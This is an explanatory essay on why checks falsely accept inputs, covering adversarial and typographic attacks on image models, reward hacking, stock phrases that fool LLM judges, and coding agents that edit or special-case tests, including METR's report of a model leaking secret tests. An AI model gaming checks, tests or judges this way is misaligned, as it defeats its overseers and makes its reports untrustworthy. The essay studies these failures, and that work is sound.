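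A slug works because the machine does not check something that matters. In this it closely resembles a fooling image, such as one that shows a baseball's stitching but no baseball. It also resembles an invariance example if it is a genuine coin or token of another kind, such as a Connecticut toll token used in the subway.

The altered cat photograph is only partly like a slug in a vending machine. If the check was meant to admit dogs, it falsely accepted the photograph, and someone searched for the input that caused the error. But the classifier failed because it responded to a feature that does not matter. Measuring another property can expose a slug, whereas the classifier already measures too many irrelevant properties.

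### A guarantee that protected the wrong label

Making a classifier less sensitive to harmless changes can make it miss changes that matter. Designers commonly choose a limit *ε* and train the classifier to keep its label for every image within that distance of a training image. Let *ε*\* be the size of the smallest change that turns a particular picture into a picture of something else. If *ε* is larger than *ε*\*, the classifier is trained to give the new picture the old label, which is now wrong. If *ε* is smaller than *ε*\*, harmless changes larger than *ε* may still fool the classifier.

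A single limit could avoid both errors only if the measure of distance agreed with human judgement about which pictures show the same thing, and ordinary measures do not. Tramèr and colleagues made two changes to a photograph of a goldfinch that were equally large by the usual measure. One replaced the bird with a pineapple, and the other added imperceptible random noise. They also proved that constructing a measure that always agrees with human judgement is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

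To see how much this matters in practice, they altered handwritten digits to make people read them as different digits. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. Forty people labelled the altered images. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 of the brightness range, automated edits changed people's answers for 37 per cent of the images and manual edits for 88 per cent.

One classifier in the test came with a mathematical proof that it would keep at least 87 per cent accuracy under changes of up to 0.4. On the automatically altered digits, its answers matched the original labels 96 per cent of the time but what people now saw only 63 per cent of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof was correct, but it relied on the false written criterion that no change of that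 size alters the digit.

An undefended network agreed with people more often than any of the robust ones. At a limit of 0.3, it correctly classified 33 per cent of the images whose meaning had changed, while two robust networks classified none of them correctly. Those percentages rest on few images, since only about a fifth of the automated attempts at that limit changed people's answers. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem but did not remove it. Tramèr and colleagues used digits because no other vision task then had strongly robust classifiers to test. They expect the trade-off to appear in other tasks as robustness improves.

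### Patches and written labels

A change of one brightness step per pixel is easy to make in a file but hard to preserve in front of a camera, because the light and angle vary. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can instead make large changes to a small area. In the linear example, changing 100 of the 10,000 pixels by 100 steps each moves the score by 4, as much as changing every pixel by one step. In 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues described printed "adversarial patches" of this kind, which people can see but which don't mislead them about the rest of the scene.

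Some image models can be misled without any calculation. OpenAI's CLIP learned from internet images paired with text, and it classifies a picture by choosing the best match from a list of labels. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports that Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was learning to read and was using text in pictures to classify them. He proposed testing whether false written labels would fool it, and Chelsea Voss confirmed that they did.

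*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* includes a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written across the image several times. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 per cent and "meerkat" 0.2 per cent. The Decoder shows an apple that CLIP classified as an iPod after someone attached a handwritten note. According to OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, such labels can fool the model when attached to real objects, as printed patches do, but need only pen and paper.

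Words in a picture often name what it shows, so they are a useful surface feature unless someone adds a false one. The list of labels also contributed to the mistake, because "apple" and "iPod" each describe part of a picture of an apple with an "iPod" note on it, and CLIP had to choose one. In informal tests, better-worded labels made the error much less common, which suggests that the model had detected the apple as well as the note.

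Written labels still caused errors in later models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots misled by stickers, cites a benchmark called SCAM, which tested 99 vision-language models (systems that process both pictures and text). False labels reduced their accuracy by an average of 26 per cent, though the effect on any particular model could be quite different. Text added by computer had much the same effect as handwriting. The problem was still common enough in July 2026 for *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) to test a remedy on five versions of CLIP and several larger models.

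### Altered images and the models of 2026

The error rates from 2013 and 2014 are for small classifiers and don't carry over to current vision-language models. Companies keep the parameters of their commercial models private, so researchers usually test these models by transfer. They alter one picture so that models they can inspect represent it similarly to a second, target picture, then submit the altered picture to the commercial model and ask for a description. The attempt succeeds if the description fits the target.

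*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports such a test in October 2026, with 1,000 pairs of pictures for each model. (An MLLM is a multimodal large language model, which takes in images as well as text.) The paper's attack had an average success rate of 66.7 per cent across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with 45.2 per cent for the strongest earlier method.

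The gap between methods was widest on GPT-5.6 Luna, where the better of two earlier methods succeeded 25 per cent of the time and the new one 55.7 per cent. The model was the same, so the lower figure had shown the limits of the older search more than the strength of the model. Newer models are not necessarily harder to fool, either. In May 2026, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* reported success rates of 69.2 per cent on Claude 4.6 and 76.5 per cent on Claude 4.7.

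These rates also depend on what counts as a success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes a strict measure that requires a similarity score of 0.9 out of 1. On six commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, four older methods never succeeded by that standard, and a fifth method succeeded 0.3 to 3.1 per cent of the time.

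If the October test counted successes by the same kind of score, its pass mark must have been lower than 0.9. If two-thirds of the descriptions had scored at least 0.9, the average similarity would have been at least 0.6, but it was 0.542. Its 66.7 per cent success rate therefore includes descriptions that match the target only loosely, and a higher pass mark would give a lower rate for the same images and models.

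## Specification gaming, where the system in training finds the gap

Researchers write special programs to search for images that fool a classifier, whereas reinforcement learning has a search built into training. An agent (a program that chooses actions) tries something, a reward function scores the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. The agent can therefore find a way past the check, as a customer does with a slug in a vending machine, but without any intent to cheat.

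The training algorithm receives only the score, so it reinforces a trick that earns reward just as it reinforces an honest success. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a program from 1998 that evolved ways of landing a simulated aircraft. The program got a perfect score by applying a force so large that the simulator could not store the number and recorded it as zero.

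### The boat in the lagoon

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), most people think the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers used the game's score as the reward because they assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

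The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat hit them. It drove in a large circle and timed its movement to knock over the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

The score may well be a fair measure of how well people race when they are trying to win, since they hit targets on their way to the finish. It stopped being a fair measure when training rewarded only the score.

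Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a form of reward shaping, giving small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping can change which behaviour earns the most reward unless it is "potential-based", meaning that it adds reward for each gain on some measure of progress and subtracts the same amount when that gain is lost. Apart from any discount for delay, a boat circling in the lagoon would then have earned no net reward from the targets each time it returned to where it started.

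### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat out of the lagoon. The following year, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the written reward function with a reward model that learned from people's choices. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. If the reward model gave the clips total rewards of *R*₁ and *R*₂, it predicted that the person would prefer the first with probability

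e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂).

A lead of 2 points, for example, corresponds to a probability of 88 per cent. One training process fitted these predictions to the choices people had made, while another taught the agent to earn the predicted reward. From 900 comparisons made in less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, which people can judge easily but would struggle to define in a formula.

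Training a system on people's judgments of video clips replaces one surface feature with another, because people can judge only what the clip shows. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It fooled the people judging the clips by putting its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

A hand that happened to line up with the object looked like a success, so people preferred those clips. The reward model learned to reward that view, and training made it more common. The agent did not need any notion of a camera or a viewer for this to happen. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

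A reward model can also fail on behaviour that nobody has judged yet. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements. The researchers concluded that people need to keep supplying comparisons as the agent changes.

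### What the highest score is worth

Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better training algorithm can make a slight flaw in the reward more serious, because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker algorithm would miss. A simple calculation shows how the strength of the search matters. Suppose that

proxy = true value + error,

where the true value and the error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone generates 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The winner's proxy score averages about 4.6, but its true value averages only about 2.3.

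The rest is luck. A candidate can get a high score by being good or by having a large error in its favour, and the winner usually has some of each. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors. With both averages at 0, the share of a score that is true value is, on average,

Var(true value) / [Var(true value) + Var(error)],

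where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Here the share is one half. The winner is still a good choice, since a random candidate averages 0 and the candidate with the highest true value would average only 3.2. But the score overstates the winner's value by 2.3, and that gap widens as the number of candidates grows.

With normal errors, then, a harder search makes the score more misleading without making the result worse. Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous because extreme values are far less rare than under a normal distribution. Suppose the error exceeds any number *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*². Among 1,000 candidates, the largest error is more than 38 about half the time, while the largest true value is about 3. The winner is nearly always the candidate with the largest error, and its true value is close to that of a candidate picked at random.

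| Candidates tried | Winner's proxy score, normal error | Winner's true value, normal error | Winner's true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

In the last column, trying more candidates makes the winner worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that this can happen when the error follows a power law, as it does here, and has a thicker tail than the true value. When it does, higher scores go with lower true values among the highest-scoring candidates.

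They also give a rough guide to how selective one can safely be when errors may be heavy-tailed. Even if the proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the true value, the safe limit is selecting the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. Training is usually far more selective than that, and few proxies are close to that accurate.

These calculations assume that the error is independent of the true value. That was not so for the boat, which could not race while it circled for undeserved points. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption. In one example, where large errors tend to come with low true values, they found that the expected true value falls towards its minimum as the required score rises. A lighter tail made it fall faster there, so the thickness of the tail alone does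 not predict the damage. When both quantities are normal and the true value varies more than the error, the expected true value keeps rising with the required score, even if the two quantities are correlated.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) calls two reward functions "unhackable" if an increase in one never reduces the other. It shows that when an agent may adopt any policy, including one that picks actions at random with chosen probabilities, a proxy and the true reward are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. A constant reward is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent can learn nothing from it. Useful unhackable pairs do exist when the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, so guaranteeing that a proxy never misleads depends on restricting what the agent can do.

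### How reward models hold up under search

Gao and colleagues measured the effect on reward models for language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used those choices to train and test proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

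They then searched for answers with high proxy scores in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score serves as the reward for training the language model. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. They fitted these curves:

best of *n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

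reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*).

*R* is the average gold score, with the score before any search set at 0. The distance *d* measures how far the search has moved the language model's answers from the original ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The coefficient *α* reflects the early gain from searching, and *β* reflects how quickly that gain wears off.

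For best-of-*n* sampling,

*d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

so picking from 1,000 answers gives a distance of about 2.4, and picking from 60,000 gives about 3.2. Suppose, for illustration, that *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2. The gold score then peaks at *α*/(2*β*) = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. It returns to 0 at a distance of 5, which would take about 200 billion. Best-of-*n* sampling goes wrong slowly because each further step in distance requires many more answers. Reinforcement learning has no such brake, since each update starts from the model that the last one produced.

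Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. Its success on the larger range is better evidence than a close fit to data they already had.

The fall in the gold score can't come from normal errors alone, because the true value would then have kept rising. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. E-rater overrewarded rare words in the same way.

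Larger reward models and more training comparisons both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the search but overshot by about the same amount. This is some evidence that a more capable system doesn't always game a check more, but the experiment compared only two sizes of language model.

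Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward as the language model moves away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depended on their settings. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a 2024 proof that if the error has a heavy tail, some policy always earns an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a low true reward with only a small penalty.

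Replacing the reward model during training should help more. If developers split training into *k* equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons for each, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts a final gold score higher by *βd* ln *k*. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same at every stage. It is consistent with what happened in Pong, where comparisons from the beginning of training were not enough.

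The experiment also treats the gold model's scores as the truth. A bad answer that the gold model scored highly would have counted as good, so the experiment could not have detected a failure like the robot hand's, in which the people themselves were fooled.

### Near-empty answers that earned a reward

Developers now also use general-purpose language models as judges to supply rewards. The judge receives a question, a correct reference answer and the response of the model in training. The reward is 1 if the judge decides that the response matches the reference, and 0 if not. This looks safer than having the judge rate quality, because it can compare the response with a correct answer.

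*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The model's responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only stock phrases of the kind that introduce a solution, which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, consistently marked correct. Researchers had designed the constant answer that beat real models on AlpacaEval, but this model learned its stock phrases during training because they were rewarded.

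The team then tried ten near-empty responses on a range of judges, using questions from five sets of reasoning problems. Some were generic opening phrases, and others contained no words. None of them answered the question, so every yes from a judge was a false acceptance. The table gives each judge's average false acceptance rate and its highest rate for any single response on any one problem set.

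| Judge | Average false acceptance rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The right-hand column better shows what could happen in training, because training settles on the responses that pass most often. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to check answers, has one of the lower averages in the table, but it accepted one of the ten responses 87 per cent of the time on a set of competition mathematics problems.

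This was not apparent from the judges' performance on real answers. On 500 ordinary responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 against 0.90, but its average false acceptance rate on the near-empty responses was more than four times GPT-4o's.

These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer ones. OpenAI had warned of this type of failure in its 2016 post about the boat, saying that adversarial examples in a learned reward function could produce "unnatural" regions of high reward that don't correspond to any sensible goal.

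Zhao and colleagues tried several remedies. One was to have the judge reason before its verdict and to take the majority of five verdicts. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent, but raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent.

Hiding the question from the judge worked much better for mathematics than for open-ended reasoning. On a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-72B's rate dropped from 87.6 per cent to zero, as the judge then only had to compare the response with the reference answer. The rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent on open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question to decide whether a differently worded answer is right.

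The most effective remedy was retraining. The team took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each, labelled these openings as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The smaller of the two judges trained on this data accepted the ten near-empty responses 0.1 per cent of the time on average, and it agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added training data, so the judge had not memorised them, but the openings it learned to reject closely resembled the test phrases. Zhao and colleagues left other cues for later study, such as phrases that suggest a model has checked its work.

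### Coding agents and their tests

Programmers check software with tests, short programs that run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. Developers also use tests to score coding agents and reward them in training. Tests cover only some of the cases the software has to handle, so code can pass every test without working properly.

A pass on an ordinary test suite doesn't show whether the agent solved the problem or gamed the tests. Zhong and colleagues therefore created tasks that an honest agent cannot pass. They had a language model alter the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description. In some tasks it changed one expected answer, for instance from 2 to 3. In others it added a second test that required a different answer to the same input. The researchers told the agent to follow the description over the tests and to stop and report any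 faulty test, so any pass was a false acceptance.

They drew 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which consists of real faults in large software projects, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming puzzles. They kept a SWE-bench task only if the original programmers' correct fix failed the altered tests.

GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected answer was wrong. On the tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent and OpenAI's o3 passed 49 per cent. The models passed far fewer of the puzzles, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent of those with one wrong answer.

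Some agents edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the output needed to pass it, or that gave a different answer each time the test repeated the same input. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

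On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92 per cent under the loosest instructions to 1 per cent under the strictest. The higher figure is hard to interpret as dishonesty, because the loosest instructions told the agent both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, and no program could do both. On SWE-bench, where the agents worked in larger projects, switching from loose to strict instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 per cent.

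Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents flag a task for a person and stop reduced cheating in some models more than others. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them avoided most of that loss. This blocked only cheating by editing the tests, so it helped most with the models that relied on that method.

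Using a second model to watch for cheating was less reliable. Two Claude models that read the agents' transcripts caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on the puzzles, but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 was supposed to stop a program from relying on outdated setting names, but the altered test expected the old name to take precedence. The agent wrote code that preferred the old name and justified it as backward compatibility. The monitor accepted the explanation, though the code defeated the purpose of the task.

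These rates do not measure how often agents cheat in normal work, where an honest solution can pass. Some agents certainly cheat there too. Zhong and colleagues read some of the transcripts that the monitors had flagged on the original tasks, and most contained real cheating.

The altered tests also show how a faulty test affects training. If a test rejects every correct solution, an agent that follows the description gets no reward, while one that works around the test is rewarded. Each such test in a training suite therefore trains the agent to game the others.

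### A model whose score depended on how its testers counted cheating

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem while testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

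METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In its trial submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

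The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer notes that the usual method put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting the cheating as success made the estimate about 24 times as long. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

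METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting a false acceptance as a success overstates what the model can do, but counting it as a failure may understate it, because the model might have been able to do the task without the shortcut. METR used other evidence, including benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far more capable than competing models. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR said the review had not changed its conclusions.

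METR counted only the cheating it detected. It found the model's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. METR said it could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer signs of cheating, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection.

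## Tracing the fault to the purpose, the written rule or the learned model

To trace a false acceptance, an owner should first ask what the check is for, because an acceptance can only be a mistake relative to that purpose. The owner should then ask whether the written rule, applied perfectly, would accept the input. If so, the rule is at fault, and a better sensor would only apply the wrong rule more accurately. If not, the fault lies in the sensor or the learned model, and the owner has to find out why the system departed from the rule.

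People can usually come close to applying the rule faultlessly. They can weigh and measure a coin with laboratory scales and callipers, have a careful person check a picture, or recalculate a reward by hand from a record of what the agent did.

### Running the procedure on real cases

The reward function was at fault in the case of the boat that circled in the lagoon, because anyone who recalculated the score would get the same number. The case of the simulated aircraft of 1998 looks similar, but there the simulator was at fault. If it had recorded the enormous force correctly, the landing would have failed under the same rule.

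For the altered photograph of a cat, the fault lies in the learned model. The label definition assigns "cat" to a picture that shows a cat, and a person applying it to the altered picture would still answer "cat".

When a validator accepts a slug, the fault can lie in the sensor or in the rule. In the coin validator example, slugs with an average reading of 5 sometimes passed a window that ended at 3. If the slugs are identical and the sensor's readings vary, the sensor is at fault, because with a perfect sensor every slug would read 5 and the validator would reject them all. If the sensor is exact and the slugs vary, the rule is at fault, because the slugs that pass are inside the window. The owner can find out which is the case by inserting one slug many times, since any variation in its readings must come from the machine.

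A learned model may also be free of fault. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020), Thomas and Uminsky describe research on medical records in which accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the best predictors of a stroke. The records showed who had seen a doctor, had the tests and received the billing code, rather than who had had a stroke. A model that predicted the code perfectly would still pick out people who use a lot of health care, so the fault was in the label definition.

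E-rater is meant to give the mark that a trained human rater would give, and a rater following the marking scheme would reject the nonsense essays produced by the BABEL generator. The fault was therefore in the trained formula, which rewarded ever rarer words even though e-rater's own features were enough to identify BABEL essays.

The designers' choice of features was also at fault, because none of the nine in the 2014 version measured whether an essay made sense. Thomas and Uminsky cite a study in which essays by students from mainland China did well on length and sophisticated vocabulary and got higher marks from the software than from expert graders. The students may have memorised passages, which make sense sentence by sentence, so a formula corrected to reject BABEL's vocabulary could still overrate their essays.

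| Input that passed | Would a faultless application accept it? | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Slug with true measurements inside the window | Yes | Written rule |
| Slug outside the window that passes because readings scatter | No | Sensor |
| BABEL essay | No, by the human marking scheme | Trained formula and choice of features |
| Altered photograph of a cat | No | Learned classifier |
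| Boat circling in the lagoon | Yes | Reward function |
| Aircraft landing with a force recorded as zero | No | Simulator |

These faults correspond to gaps between the ideal, design and revealed specifications. The terms come from a 2018 post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind, which Vika (2018) announced on the forum LessWrong in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. A faulty rule is a gap between the ideal and the design, while a faulty sensor or classifier is a gap between the design and the revealed specification, which is how the system behaves in use. An agent can expose a bad design by following it exactly, as the boat did. Using these terms assumes that an ideal exists, which is why the first step of the procedure is to ask what the check is for.

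### A vending machine moves to Panama

A machine's internal workings don't determine its purpose. In the 1980s the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this with a drinks machine that accepts US quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the machine into an internal state he calls Q. Certain slugs also put it into state Q, by the same laws of physics. Dennett argued that the machine is a quarter detector, rather than a quarter-or-slug detector, only because its designers, builders, owners and users intend it to detect quarters.

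He then imagined sending the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so standard vending machines could not distinguish between the two coins, although they look different. In a Panamanian drinks machine, the quarter-balboa is the right coin and the US quarter is a slug. The machine still accepts the same set of objects, *A*, but the intended set, *I*, has changed, so the false acceptances have changed too.

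Dennett also asked when the change happens. If the holder of Panama's Pepsi-Cola franchise selects the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts is a correct identification. If the machine arrives by accident, its first acceptance doesn't count as identifying anything until somebody notices that the machine is useful and puts it to work. A counter inside might still show the 1,435,792 coins it took in America, but nothing inside the machine would determine when the change happened.

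If the exchange rate were exactly 25 cents, a Panamanian owner might be happy with either coin, and then neither would be a slug. An owner who moves a check to a new place or a new use should therefore restate its purpose before counting its errors. Purpose also determines whether CLIP, an image model, made a mistake when it labelled an apple an iPod because of a handwritten note. The label was wrong if the user wanted the name of the object, but not if the user wanted to know what the note said. If the user never decided which they wanted, the label isn't evidence of a fault in the model.

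Dennett expected his opponents to accept all this for machines. When he raised the example of a slug in a vending machine, Jerry Fodor called it irrelevant because artefacts have only derived intentionality. Intentionality is the property of being about something. An encyclopedia is about the world only because people write and use it that way, so its intentionality derives from theirs. Dennett said that Fodor, John Searle and Fred Dretske all believed that human minds, by contrast, have an original intentionality that comes from nobody else. Dretske, citing Searle with approval, wrote in 1985 that he might lack specialised skills but lacked nothing essential to a rational agent, whereas even the most sophisticated computers lacked something essential.

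The disagreement begins when a person makes the journey. Suppose Jones travels to a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses, and he sees one. Dennett thought there need be no fact about whether Jones wrongly believes he is seeing a horse or rightly believes he is seeing a schmorse. On the view he rejected, there is such a fact, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett imagined someone who builds a robot to protect their hibernating body until the year 2401. The robot has to make its own plans, but its purposes derive from that person's. Dennett argued that people are in the robot's position, because natural selection designed them to preserve their genes. He held that when two accounts of what a state is for are equally well supported, nothing deeper settles what the state means.

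Dennett admitted that he could not refute the other side in a single chapter, and the robot example will probably not persuade anyone who finds it obvious that Jones has one belief or the other. But diagnosing a coin validator or an image classifier does not require settling this dispute. Both sides agree that an artefact gets its purpose from people, so its purpose has to be found in what the owner wants and cannot be discovered by examining the circuits or the network.

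### What a misled classifier has learned

When a classifier is at fault for mislabelling an altered photograph, the cause may still be unclear. The network may have a quirk that another training run would not reproduce, or it may have learned a pattern that people can't see but that does help to tell cats from dogs. The next model trained on the same data is likely to learn that pattern too.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that such patterns are a major cause of adversarial examples. They treat a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the label *y* is either 1 or −1, a feature is useful when

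*E*[*y* *f*(*x*)] > 0,

where *E* is the average over ordinary images. It is robustly useful when the average stays above zero even after the worst permitted change *δ* to each image:

*E*[min *y* *f*(*x* + *δ*)] > 0,

where the minimum is over all permitted changes.

Suppose an animal's outline has an average of 0.8, and small changes to the pixels can lower it by at most 0.1. The average stays at 0.7 or above, so the outline is robust. A faint texture has an average of 0.5, but the same small changes can lower it by 2, to −1.5, where the texture points to the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the model learns to use both.

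To find out whether real pictures contain useful features that aren't robust, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They changed each image imperceptibly so that an existing network gave it a chosen wrong label, then recorded that label as the right one. To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary pictures with their true labels, where guessing would score 10 per cent.

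When they chose the wrong labels at random, the new network scored 63.3 per cent. In a second version, they gave all the pictures in a class the same wrong label, so that everything a person could see in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer. The network still scored 43.7 per cent. The second result is stronger evidence, because a small alteration can also slightly strengthen visible features, which might have helped the network when the labels were random.

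Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that quirks exist as well. He altered pictures so that they fooled one network while ten others still labelled them correctly. The pictures fooled their target 98.6 per cent of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8 per cent of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial examples fooled a newly trained network 52.1 per cent of the time. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with these pictures, the network trained on them labelled only 2.5 per cent of the test pictures correctly. It gave 75.9 per cent of them the shifted label, as a person who had learned from the same collection would have done.

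Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). The first column of results in the table comes from Ilyas and colleagues, except the last row, which comes from Nakkiran.

| Training pictures | Original test accuracy | Accuracy when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, true labels | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Ordinary alteration, random labels | 63.3% | 62.0% |
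| Ordinary alteration, shifted labels | 43.7% | 33.4% |
| Alteration aimed at one network only, random labels | None given | 11.3% |
| Alteration aimed at one network only, shifted labels | 2.5% | 7.8% |

Nakkiran also built a case with no misleading pattern to learn. Each picture was all black or all white, with a little noise, and one label in ten was wrong. A simple classifier could have withstood very large changes to these pictures. A deep network trained until it matched nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change about one-ninetieth as large. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

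Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had claimed only that repairing every quirk would not be enough, because the useful features would remain. They had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Nakkiran's result doesn't contradict their claim. Nakkiran also objected that their definition is too loose, since every robust feature has a non-robust twin that agrees with it on all ordinary data. The definition does allow such constructions, as Ilyas and colleagues concede for one example. The experiment is better evidence than the definition, because a network can't reach 43.7 per cent accuracy by learning a feature that is useless on ordinary pictures.

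Nakkiran pointed out that someone able to alter every training picture imperceptibly could make the trained classifier give shifted answers while leaving all the labels correct. He calculated from the original result that the classifier would do so 43.7 per cent of the time. An owner auditing the training data by eye would find nothing wrong with the pictures or labels.

### Telling a quirk from a feature

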